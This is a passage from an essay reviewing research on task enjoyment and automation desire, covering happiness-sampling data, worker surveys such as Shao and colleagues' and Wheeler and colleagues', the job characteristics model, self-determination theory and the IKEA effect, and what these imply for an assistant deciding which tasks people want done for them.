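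Wishing to be elsewhere is weak evidence that someone wants a particular task automated. A programmer absorbed in tracking down a bug may truthfully say, when asked, that she'd rather be at the beach. But if an AI system takes over the bug, she will stay at her desk and do something else, which may be less absorbing.

### The hour and the task behind an average

An activity's average rating covers all the hours people spend on it, but automation often removes only some of those hours. In the Mappiness data, working between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a weekday lowered happiness by 5.4 points, while working on a weekday evening or at a weekend lowered it by about 8. An assistant that saves someone an hour of Saturday work may therefore bring more relief than the average for work suggests.

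People may enjoy an activity such as gardening and still want help with just the last hour, so rating it as pleasant doesn't show that they want to do all of it themselves. White and Dolan concede that their ratings can't show what would happen if people moved time from one activity to another, because nobody knows how much each extra hour adds.

The averages also come only from people who did the activity. On the day they described, 16 percent of the Texas women exercised. Their good mood is weak evidence about how the other 84 percent would have felt if they had exercised.

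Activity categories are also broad. Mappiness had a single box for "Working, studying," so a doctor who loves talking to patients and dreads the paperwork would tick the same box for both. Some of the difference is visible in responses where people ticked a second box. People who were working and chatting were about as happy as when they weren't working, while those who combined work with admin or finances were 7.9 points less happy. Working at home lowered happiness by 2.9 points and working at a workplace by 6.5.

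*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports a survey of workers about 171 tasks from 22 occupations, which is closer to the level at which an assistant has to decide. The survey asked about the meaning of those tasks but did not sample workers' feelings while they did them. For now, the available evidence is either momentary ratings of broad activities or more general judgments of specific tasks.

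### People mispredict what they will enjoy

An assistant could ask people what they enjoy instead of relying on these averages. To check how well such answers match experience, Krueger and colleagues asked 252 Texas women how much they liked 13 activities in general, and compared the ranking with the one from the diaries. Child care ranked second in the general ratings but ninth in the diaries, while socializing after work ranked seventh in the ratings but first in the diaries.

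The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.69. Relaxing was near the top of both and commuting to work was last in both, so people's general beliefs about the order are broadly right. Different women answered the two surveys, which could explain some of the mismatch. If reward counts as a kind of enjoyment, the women who ranked child care second may have been right.

A 1986 British survey, also cited by Krueger and colleagues, avoids the problem of different samples. Married couples said how much they enjoyed various activities in general, then kept a diary for five days and rated their enjoyment of each half-hour. Their general answers were poor predictors of their diary ratings, explaining only 10 percent of the differences between people in how much they enjoyed cooking and 11 percent for supervising children. Five days is a short record, though, so an unusual week could make an accurate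 general answer look wrong.

These are general ratings, not forecasts, but Krueger and colleagues argue that the beliefs behind such ratings also shape people's predictions of how they will feel next time. People's memories and predictions therefore tend to agree even when both are wrong. Someone who believes she hates writing speeches will expect to hate the next one, so she will hand it over. If she writes one and enjoys it, she may still remember speechwriting as a chore.

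A request to have a task done depends on a prediction of how the task would feel, so a person may ask an assistant to do something she would have enjoyed. But the evidence concerns people in general, and an assistant can't tell from it which requests are mistaken. It is a reason to give somewhat less weight to broad statements such as "I hate cooking" and more to a report of how cooking went last night.

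### Feelings during AI-assisted work

The latest American module predates ChatGPT, and no published study appears to have prompted people at random moments to compare how work feels with and without AI. The closest study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), followed 22 software developers at SAP, a German software company, through three days of their normal work. The developers logged each task and rated their mental load and productivity.

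In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), the first report from the study, developers logged 445 tasks and used AI on 120 of them. Both mental load and productivity were higher on tasks with AI. The developers chose when to use it, so they may have turned to it for harder tasks. A higher mental load isn't necessarily unpleasant, since flow requires a challenge, and the log didn't record whether the developers enjoyed the work.

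Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 respondents, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, respondents reported less deep focus, less control over code and design, and more switching between tasks. Their ratings for writing and fixing code differed little on average. People with at least five years' experience reported bigger differences.

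If programmers get much of their flow from work, losing deep focus could take away some of the value of doing it, even for someone glad to finish sooner. But these were general ratings made from memory, and ratings of that kind matched experience poorly for cooking and child care. Experienced programmers may also miss the way they used to work and judge the new way more harshly than they would have while working.

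Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 employees twice. People who used AI more in the first survey had lower intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and more burnout in the second. Surveying people twice helps show which came first, but a growing workload could still increase both AI use and burnout. The study also doesn't show whether AI had taken over the tasks people liked or the ones they didn't.

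### What the ratings imply about one cook

In the Mappiness data, cooking ranked 24th of the 40 activities and raised happiness by 2.1 points, while admin and finances lowered it by 2.5 points. An assistant that doesn't know whether someone wants to cook should therefore be slower to offer to have dinner delivered than to offer to do their accounts.

The size of that adjustment depends on how much a person's happiness varies from moment to moment. If one person's happiness scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 points, a moment of cooking has about a 55 percent chance of being happier than his average moment, and a moment of admin has about a 45 percent chance. If the assistant uses those chances as its prior that he wants to do the task himself, the data from 1.3 million responses shift that prior about five points from 50 percent, up for cooking and down for admin. Halving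 the standard deviation would change the two figures only to 59 and 39 percent.

White and Dolan found a similar pattern in their diary data. The type of activity explained 7 percent of the variation in pleasure and 23 percent of the variation in reward, so ratings of reward may make a somewhat stronger prior. Most of the variation in both ratings was between people or between episodes.

Even an unreliable statement from a person about how much they like an activity can be a better guide to their enjoyment of it than the population average. If general opinions explain 10 percent of the differences in how much people enjoy cooking, someone who rates cooking one standard deviation above the typical rating has about a 63 percent chance of enjoying it more than the typical cook. Whether or not they do, they may want dinner delivered on a given night.

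## What people say they want automated

Ratings of how an activity feels don't show whether someone wants a machine to take it over, so researchers have also asked people directly. An assistant could use the answers as a prior, but people may turn down automation either because they love the task or just because they doubt that a machine could do it. Better machines may remove that doubt without giving anyone a reason to stop loving the task.

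Researchers were asking people what they wanted automated before AI agents could finish whole tasks. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2019 framework by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust determine which tasks people will hand over to AI. Lubars and Tan surveyed people about 100 tasks and found that they rarely wanted AI to have full control. Trust was the factor most closely related to their preferences. In robotics, BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated everyday activities, drew on a survey that asked people what they wanted robots to do for them. Unlike Lubars and Tan's survey, it didn't look for the reasons behind people's answers. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, since respondents had to imagine machines that hardly anyone had used.

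### Workers on their own tasks

The largest survey of what workers want automated is *Future of Work with AI Agents*, by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025). Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do, and the researchers kept those that can be done on a computer and are done at least monthly. Workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they had done before.

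Each worker began with a short spoken interview about their job. For each task, they first rated how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed doing it, leaving salary aside. They then rated their automation desire. The researchers told them to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and asked, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The five answers were "not at all," "slightly," "moderately," "a lot" and "entirely," scored from one to five.

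Shao and colleagues count an average score above three as a positive attitude, and 46.1 percent of the tasks met that threshold. Few tasks had extreme averages, with about 7 percent at four or more and about 6 percent at two or less. An average near three could mean that everyone wants moderate help, or that half the workers want the task automated and the other half want to keep it.

Workers who gave a score of three or more could choose several reasons for it. In 69 percent of these responses, they said automating the task would free time for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 47 percent, and stressful or draining in 26 percent. In terms of DeSerpa's formula, they mentioned the value of using the time elsewhere more often than the unpleasantness of the task.

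In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks had an average above three. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious" but ruled out using it to create content. Another said they would never use AI to replace artists but might let it summarize their own tasks. Both wanted help with parts of the job, so an assistant that took the sector's low score to mean workers want no help would withhold help that these two would welcome.

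The lowest-scoring tasks include some that people plausibly do for their own sake. Editors gave writing stories and articles 1.60, and graphic designers gave creating designs and layouts 1.78. But the lowest score, 1.50, went to two tasks that few people would do for their own sake. Ticket agents gave it to tracing lost baggage, and logistics analysts gave it to contacting vendors about materials.

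The same kind of work can also score very differently in different jobs. Accountants rated preparing and examining financial records 1.75, while online merchants rated calculating their revenue and expenses 4.40. This may be because accountants make their living from the accounts, while for merchants they are a distraction from selling. If so, seeing that someone is working on a spreadsheet gives an assistant very little evidence of whether they want to hand it over.

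### How little enjoyment explains

Shao and colleagues found that desire for automation had a rank correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about job loss. A rank correlation compares the order of two lists. For enjoyment, a value of −1 would mean that ranking tasks by how much people enjoyed them gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how much people wanted them automated, and zero would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

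Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes with the other:

(−0.28)² ≈ 0.08

(−0.22)² ≈ 0.05

Enjoyment accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in how much workers want tasks automated, and worry about job loss for about 5 percent. Suppose an assistant divides all the tasks into a more enjoyed half and a less enjoyed half, and holds back from the more enjoyed half. If the underlying scores follow the usual bell curves, about 41 percent of the tasks it holds back from will be in the half that workers are keener to automate.

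The reported significance levels fit a comparison of 844 task averages better than a comparison of individual ratings. If the correlations were calculated from those averages, they describe differences between tasks, not between people. A bookkeeper who enjoys reconciling accounts far more than her colleagues do might be much less willing to have that task automated, and the averages would not show it.

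The order of the questions may also have affected the result. Workers who had just said they enjoyed a task may have felt some pressure to be consistent and say they wanted to keep it, which would make the link look stronger than it is. But each average rests on only a handful of ratings, and random error in averages usually makes a link look weaker. These data cannot show which effect is larger.

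DeSerpa's formula roughly predicts a weak link, since enjoyment is only one of its two terms. Worry about job loss is a further motive, which the formula leaves out. A payroll clerk may find payroll dull and still want to keep doing it because it pays her rent. She would give the same answer as a colleague who loves the work, although she would probably be glad to have an AI system do her own taxes.

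### Travel, messages and moods

Wheeler and colleagues asked people much the same question about other parts of their lives. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each of their 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area. Respondents rated automation desire from zero (none of the task) to four (all of it). The table also gives the median one-time payment people said they would make for an automated version of the task.

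| Area of life | Examples of scenarios | Average automation desire (0 to 4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking trips, tracking lost baggage | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | Practicing a language, coding | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | Finding recipes, planning repairs | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | Budgeting, canceling subscriptions | 2.07 | $10 |
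| Workplace | Claiming expenses, applying for jobs | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication, planning workouts | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | Writing stories, editing video | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | Journaling, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 | $5 |

The order is plausible, but the average answers for the top and bottom areas differ by less than one step on the scale. Individual answers were much more spread out, with 16 percent across all areas being "none" and 15 percent "the entire amount." The published averages and percentages imply that the area of life accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers. The rest comes from differences between scenarios in the same area, differences between people, and chance variation in how a person answered.

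Answers varied even on mental health, where 32 percent were "none" and 10 percent were "the entire amount." Personal finance was more evenly divided, with 19 percent at one extreme and 17 percent at the other. An assistant that gave everyone moderate help with their budget would match the average answer but disappoint more than a third of the people it served.

The areas also combine different kinds of tasks. Communication includes translating documents, summarizing meetings and dealing with customer service as well as drafting messages, so its high average doesn't show that people want their messages to friends written for them. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, which the researchers considered too few to compare individual tasks.

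Ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage the lowest score in the survey by Shao and colleagues, but lost baggage was one of five scenarios in the highest-scoring area of the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. Wheeler and colleagues report no separate score for baggage, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it would make sense for travelers to want a machine to trace their bags and for ticket agents to want to keep doing it themselves.

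The respondents were not typical Americans. All had used AI, 62 percent viewed it positively, and more than half used a language model at least daily. People with less experience of AI might give lower scores throughout and rank the areas differently.

### Doubts about the machine

Both surveys asked people to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely. If respondents had fully accepted this, their trust in AI should have made little difference to their answers, but it was the strongest predictor that Wheeler and colleagues found.

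The regression controlled for the area of life and the respondent's age, income and experience with AI, among other factors. A one-point increase in trust in the AI agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.473-point increase in automation desire. A one-point increase in worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a 0.077-point decrease. Two otherwise identical people at opposite ends of the trust scale would therefore differ by about 1.9 points in automation desire, compared with about 0.3 points for two people at opposite ends of the worry scale.

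Answers to the worry question don't show that trust matters six times as much as enjoyment, because the question is about a person's whole life. Someone who likes planning trips may not expect life to feel emptier if an AI system writes a packing list. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who had done a task how they felt about doing it, and gave those who wanted little or no automation the option of answering "I enjoy doing this task myself." Their paper doesn't report how either answer related to how much automation people wanted. The published results still lack the most direct test of whether people want to keep doing the everyday tasks they like.

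Another problem is that the regression controlled for how much people wanted the AI to lead in a team, which is close to measuring their desire for automation a second time. If people who value doing a task themselves are also reluctant to let an AI lead, part of the effect of that value will be attributed to the leadership variable, and the figure for lost fulfillment will be too small.

Trust in AI can also make it harder to interpret how much people want a task automated. Trust was lowest for mental health, at 2.49 out of five, and among the highest for travel, at 3.32. Desire for automation followed the same pattern. Someone may keep a journal because writing it helps them think, or because they don't trust an AI system with their feelings. We can't tell from the low score for mental health which reason is more common. Desire for automation could also affect trust, if people who badly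 want to be rid of a chore persuade themselves that AI can do it.

A Harvard Business School survey more clearly separates doubts about what AI can do from other objections. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people rated each occupation in their sample twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30 percent to 58 percent.

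Because the same people judged the same occupations, differences between respondents can't explain the increase. Much of the resistance to automation must have come from doubts about what AI could do or what it would cost. The size of the increase is less certain, because people who answer a question twice with one detail changed can easily guess that the detail is meant to matter.

People had strong moral objections to automating about 12 percent of occupations, however capable the AI, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). These occupations included funeral directors, athletes, artists, clergy and childcare workers. The same article notes that Friis and Riley didn't ask people about automating their own occupations. The answers therefore show what people would accept as customers or citizens, not what they want to do themselves. A childcare worker might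 agree that no machine should replace her and still be glad to hand over the attendance records, and a data entry clerk might want to keep a job that the public would readily automate.

How quickly a worker's answer goes out of date depends on her reason for giving it, which matters to an assistant relying on old answers. Shao and colleagues finished collecting their ratings in May 2025. A worker who wanted to keep a task because AI made too many mistakes may have changed her mind as the systems improved, but a more capable system gives her no reason to do so if she kept the task because she liked it. Among the workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, 45 percent mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, which was the most common concern and the one that better technology could address. Losing their job was mentioned by 23 percent,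 and AI's lack of human qualities by 16 percent.

### Help needed and help wanted

Shao and colleagues also wanted to measure how far people wish to stay involved when AI does part of a task. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- **H1:** The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
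- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, equal partnership. Editors were the only group who most often chose H5. AI experts also rated the tasks on the same scale, and workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 percent of tasks. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of human involvement workers desire, and warn of friction as AI becomes more capable.

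But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively," not how much they wanted. That is a question about what AI can do, and a person's answer can be the opposite of what they want. Someone who hates doing her taxes may think an AI system would need her constant involvement, because only she knows what the receipts are for. She would answer H5, even though she would love to have nothing to do with it. The woman with the wedding speech may answer H1 because she thinks an AI system could write a perfectly good one without her, and still want to write it herself.

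The gap between workers and experts may therefore be partly a disagreement about the technology. In some occupations the gap was reversed. Aerospace engineers most often chose H3, while experts most often rated the engineers' tasks H5. This is probably because the engineers had a higher opinion of what AI could do, not because they wanted to be less involved in their own work.

Wheeler and colleagues asked a similar question about how much collaboration a task would need, and their results support this reading. After controlling for trust and the other factors, they found no link between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted automated. If the question had measured a wish to stay involved, people who gave higher answers should have wanted less automation.

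People's written descriptions of how an AI system should do each task are more informative. For scheduling appointments, 77 percent of the classifiable answers involved the system acting by itself. For support during emotional distress, 92 percent involved it helping or working alongside the person. One respondent said a system that adjusts health routines should work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes." Another wanted proof that a subscription agent had canceled the subscription.

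Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy and say that people often favored it. Yet people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8 percent of the answers. More people probably want that right, because nobody asked about approval and many may assume that an assistant will check before spending their money. Still, the evidence that most people want a final say is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

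Wanting to approve a task is different from wanting to do it, as it was for the people who paid to keep control of a bet. The respondent who wants to review changes to his health routine only wants to make the final decision, so a short message asking him to confirm the changes would satisfy him.

### What people say they would pay

Asking people how much they would pay to have a task automated might show how strongly they want it. The median amount respondents said they would pay was $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription. About three in ten answers were zero in each case. One person offered $200,000 for a single task, which shows that people can name any price in a survey because they don't have to pay it.

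The areas rank differently by median payment than by automation desire. Travel had the highest automation desire but tied with mental health for the lowest median payment. Workplace tasks were in the lower half for automation desire but had the highest payment. The rankings may differ because what people pay depends on how long a task takes as well as how much they value each hour saved. Writing a packing list takes a few minutes, while applying for jobs can take weeks. People may also be unwilling to pay for travel help because many websites already provide it free.

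Desire for automation was a better predictor of whether people would pay than of how much. Each additional point of desire made the odds of offering any payment for a one-time service about 1.4 times as high. Among people who offered something, desire had no clear relationship with the amount, which depended more on how much money people expected to save or spend as a result of using AI. An assistant that inferred the strength of someone's desire from the amount they offered would therefore mostly be measuring the financial effect they expected.

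### Different wishes in the same job

To set a prior, an assistant could look up a user's occupation and the task, find the average automation desire, and act accordingly. Shao and colleagues tested how much the task itself contributes to a worker's answer. Using a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as education, experience and attitudes to AI, they divided the remaining variation into a part that belongs to the task, 0.066, and everything else, 1.254:

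0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Differences between tasks accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in answers. The other 95 percent combines lasting differences between people who do the same task with the randomness of any single answer, and the model can't separate the two. Some of the apparent disagreement between two accountants might disappear if they answered again on another day.

The same figures show how cautiously an assistant should treat the average for any one task. Workers rated about four tasks each, so a typical average rests on roughly seven ratings. Averaging seven ratings divides the second part of the variation by seven, and the share of the differences between averages that reflects the tasks themselves is then about:

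0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/7) ≈ 0.27

Suppose the average over all tasks is 3, and seven workers give one task an average of 4.5. The best estimate for that task is about 3.4, because roughly three quarters of its gap from the overall average probably comes from who happened to answer. This applies most to extreme scores. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments a perfect 5.00, but a few enthusiastic respondents are enough to produce that score.

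Shao and colleagues also looked at a subset of 238 tasks, where the task accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. They had selected these tasks because workers agreed about them and because their averages were far from the overall average, so a higher figure was almost guaranteed.

People's use of AI at work varies widely within jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on four rounds of a national survey conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI to help with. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In 40 percent of occupations, between 20 and 50 percent of workers did, so it was common for people in the same job to differ in whether they used it. No more than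 70 percent of workers used AI for any one task.

A person's occupation accounted for less than 18 percent of the variation in who used AI. Bick and colleagues found that the task a worker was doing accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13 percent, but also accounting for which individual was answering raised it to 44 percent. Some workers use AI for much of their work and others for very little, and their demographics hardly predict which.

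Those individual differences measure desire only indirectly, because an employer may forbid AI or a worker may never have learned to use it. Bick and colleagues found that people who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, which suggests that some of the difference comes from practice. (Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, though either could cause the other.) The survey also counted any regular help from AI, so it doesn't distinguish a worker who asks for comments on a draft from one who hands over the whole report.

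Workers can want a task automated and still make little use of AI. Data entry keyers rated their desire to automate storing completed documents at 4.33 on average, among the highest of any task. Yet Bick and colleagues found that only 27 percent of data entry keyers used generative AI, compared with the 56 percent they would have predicted from the occupation's exposure to AI. They suggest that clerical workers may face rules about confidential data or lack the technical skills. An assistant that saw how little these workers used AI might wrongly conclude that they wanted to do the filing themselves.

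Shao and colleagues report a more striking mismatch between desire and use. The ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. They take this as a sign that usage records don't capture what many workers want. The conclusion is reasonable, but the number is weak evidence for it. An occupation with few workers will produce few chats however much those workers want automation, and early chatbot users were not representative of the workforce.

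The records may also assign chats to the wrong jobs. Bick and colleagues point out that software that classifies chats usually has the text but not the user's occupation. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. A nurse tidying up a report and a professional editor can produce much the same chat, so an assistant that reads only the request may also mistake the nurse for an editor.

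## Why some tasks are worth doing oneself

Surveys can show that editors want to keep writing their own stories, but not what they would lose if a machine wrote them. An assistant that knew what makes a task worth doing oneself could look for the same features in tasks that no survey has covered. Psychologists have studied these features since at least the 1950s, mostly to help employers design jobs that people would want to do well.

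### What makes a job motivating

The most influential theory from this research is the job characteristics model. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed that people feel good about their work when they learn that they personally did well at something they care about. A doctor who never hears how her patients fared will miss some of that feeling. So will a clerk who followed the manual at every step and can't take credit for the result. In the model, five characteristics of a job make the feeling more likely:

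- Skill variety is how many different activities and skills the job requires.
- Task identity is how far the job involves doing a whole piece of work, from beginning to end, with a visible outcome.
- Task significance is how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- Autonomy is how much freedom the person has to schedule the work and decide how to do it.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows the person how well they are doing.

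Skill variety, task identity and task significance make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback tells them what the result was. Hackman and Oldham combined the five into a single score:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each characteristic is rated from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Because autonomy and feedback are multipliers, a very low rating on either pulls down the whole score, however good the rest of the job is. Low skill variety reduces the score less, since it is averaged with two other characteristics that can make up for it.

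Suppose a woman writes grant applications for a charity, and her employer is considering two ways to use an AI system. The system could decide what each application should say and leave her to write it up, or it could do the research and budgets and leave the decisions to her. The ratings below are invented.

| | Her job now | AI makes the decisions | AI does research and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
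| Skill variety | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Task identity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Task significance | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Feedback | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Motivating potential | 120 | 24 | 93 |
| Simple sum | 27 | 23 | 23 |

Each change takes four points off one characteristic. The two changes do equal damage if the characteristics should be added together, but taking away her decisions does far more damage if they should be multiplied.

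The evidence slightly favors a simple sum over Hackman and Oldham's formula. They compared the two in a survey of 658 employees in 62 jobs. The formula had a correlation of 0.46 with how motivated people felt by the work itself, 0.49 with general job satisfaction, and 0.63 with satisfaction with opportunities to grow. The sum had slightly higher correlations of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.67, though Hackman and Oldham considered the differences too small to matter in practice. Fried and Ferris (1987) later reviewed nearly 200 studies in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model*. According to Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001), in *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, they also found that the sum predicted work outcomes better. Boonzaier and colleagues describe only one exception, a study of 94 nursing employees in which the formula was better at detecting whether people respond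 differently to the same kind of job.

These results don't settle the question for AI, because few of the jobs in the data are likely to have resembled the middle column of the table. Hackman and Oldham noted that jobs are often either good in several ways at once or bad all round. When the five characteristics rise and fall together, adding their scores ranks jobs in much the same order as multiplying them. An AI system that makes the decisions and leaves a person to carry them out could create varied, important jobs with almost no autonomy, and older studies provide little evidence about how people would feel in them.

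The model has more serious weaknesses than its arithmetic. Employees rated their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the link between the two. Boonzaier and colleagues report that in later research the characteristics were strongly related to satisfaction and motivation but only weakly to performance and absence. Those weak links matter more to employers than to an assistant trying to estimate process value.

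Hackman and Oldham expected challenging jobs to suit some people better than others. They measured employees' need for growth by asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, such as one with important decisions to make and one with pleasant colleagues. The correlation between a job's motivating potential and the employee's motivation was 0.52 among the quarter of employees with the strongest need for growth and 0.27 among the quarter with the weakest. Boonzaier and colleagues conclude that later studies cast serious doubt on this difference. Even in the original data, the correlation was positive for both groups, so an assistant shouldn't assume that someone in a routine job has no interest in the more demanding parts of it.

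A task can also be rewarding without being important. Hackman and Oldham pointed out that many puzzles and parlor games are absorbing because they test people's skills, although nothing depends on the result. Someone who asks for help with a crossword clue probably doesn't want the whole grid filled in.

### Three psychological needs

The job characteristics model leaves out the company of other people. Hackman and Oldham did ask in their questionnaire how much a job involves working with others, but the answer doesn't count toward the score. Self-determination theory, a broader account of motivation, gives relationships a larger role. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (2000) lists three innate psychological needs: competence (feeling able to do things well), autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), and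 relatedness (feeling connected to others). Meeting these needs improves people's motivation and mental health, and being prevented from meeting them harms both.

Writing a wedding speech can meet all three needs. The woman finds that she can make a room laugh, decides what to say about her brother, and feels closer to him as she writes. If an assistant writes the speech from a list of facts, she may still feel close to him when she delivers it, but she will have had less chance to learn that she can write one herself.

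In self-determination theory, people can act autonomously without enjoying a task or doing it unaided. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) distinguishes doing something for its own sake from doing it for a further reason that one has made one's own. Research, mainly in education, links both to good outcomes. A man who cleans his elderly mother's flat every week may dislike cleaning and still be acting autonomously, because he believes a son should do it. His sighs about the bathroom are poor evidence that he wants to send a cleaning service. Someone who freely decides to hand over her tax return also keeps her autonomy.

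The two theories differ on how much needs vary between people. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) describes the three needs as innate and essential for well-being, which implies that everyone has them, while Hackman and Oldham treated the need for growth as varying from person to person. But even if everyone needs to feel competent, someone can meet that need by climbing or playing the piano instead of by working on spreadsheets. Self-determination theory therefore helps explain why people value doing things themselves, but an assistant can't use it to predict which things a particular person will choose.

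### Effort and the things people make

People usually avoid effort when they can get the same result without it. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that effort can also add value to what it produces and to the activity itself. Few mountaineers, for example, would accept a helicopter ride to the summit, because reaching it means more to them when they have climbed to it.

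The best-known experiments on this are in *The IKEA Effect* (2012), by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely. In one, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box and others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 to keep their box, compared with $0.48 from the others. In a second experiment, people who folded origami cranes and frogs bid $0.23 for their own creations. Other people bid only $0.05 for the same origami and $0.27 for origami made by experts, so the makers valued their own amateur work almost as highly as others valued expert work.

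Marko Sarstedt and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2017 replication, but it is less clear that effort is the cause. In *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018), Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood found that children begin to value their own creations more at about age five. Among five- and six-year-olds, more effort didn't increase the effect, and ownership alone couldn't explain it. The researchers suggest that children come to see what they make as part of themselves. If that is also true of adults, an assistant that makes a task easier may do little harm as long as the result still feels like the person's own work.

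The experiments also bear on how far to trust a request for help. Norton and colleagues assigned people to build, so the builders weren't only people who already liked building things. Someone who would never choose to build a box may value it more after building it, and she has no reason to mention this when she asks for help. However, the sums were tiny, and offering more money for the finished object doesn't show that anyone enjoyed making it.

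The extra value may also exist only for the maker. This matters less for an origami frog that nobody else has to look at than for a wedding speech that a hundred guests have to listen to. If writing the speech makes the woman like it more than the guests will, an assistant can tell her which jokes don't work without taking over the writing.

### Tasks that say who someone is

Some tasks matter because they let people see themselves as a certain kind of person. In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni report six studies of products for activities such as cooking, driving, fishing and cycling. People who strongly identified with an activity were less keen on automated features that made it hard to credit themselves with the result. Some of the studies were experiments and others were only correlational, but the pattern appeared across several kinds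 of product.

Those people resisted losing the credit, so they may welcome automation that doesn't take it away. A keen baker might refuse a machine that mixes, kneads and bakes the loaf, yet be happy with an oven that holds its temperature. Outsiders often can't tell which parts of an activity earn a person credit. For example, some anglers would call choosing flies the whole point of fishing, though many people would find it tedious.

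Work is also part of many people's identity. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 64 percent of American workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their personal identity, and 70 percent said the same of their sense of meaning and purpose. Among all adults, 65 percent agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

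These answers are about having a job, which may have little to do with its individual tasks. An even larger share of workers, 81 percent, said paid work was important to their role in their family, and that probably depends more on earning a wage than on the work itself. A nurse may be proud of the job and still hate filling in charts. The statement about dignity also starts from the premise that AI has already made work less meaningful, so people can agree with it without expecting that to happen. When asked separately what they expected, 62 percent said most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling.

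### When it matters who did it

An apology or a letter to a friend loses much of its value if someone else writes it. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei tested a similar idea with 208 adults. Participants wrote to an imaginary friend about a situation such as feeling burned out, and all received much the same supportive reply. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the message felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. Help from another person had a similar effect, which suggests that participants objected more to the friend's lack of effort than to the use of AI.

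The participants knew the friend was fictional, but the experiment isolates authorship fairly well because the reply served its purpose and only the account of how it was written differed. The result also means that a sender's wishes aren't enough to decide whether handing off a message is a good idea. The sender may be delighted to save ten minutes, but some of the downside falls on a friend the assistant never hears from.

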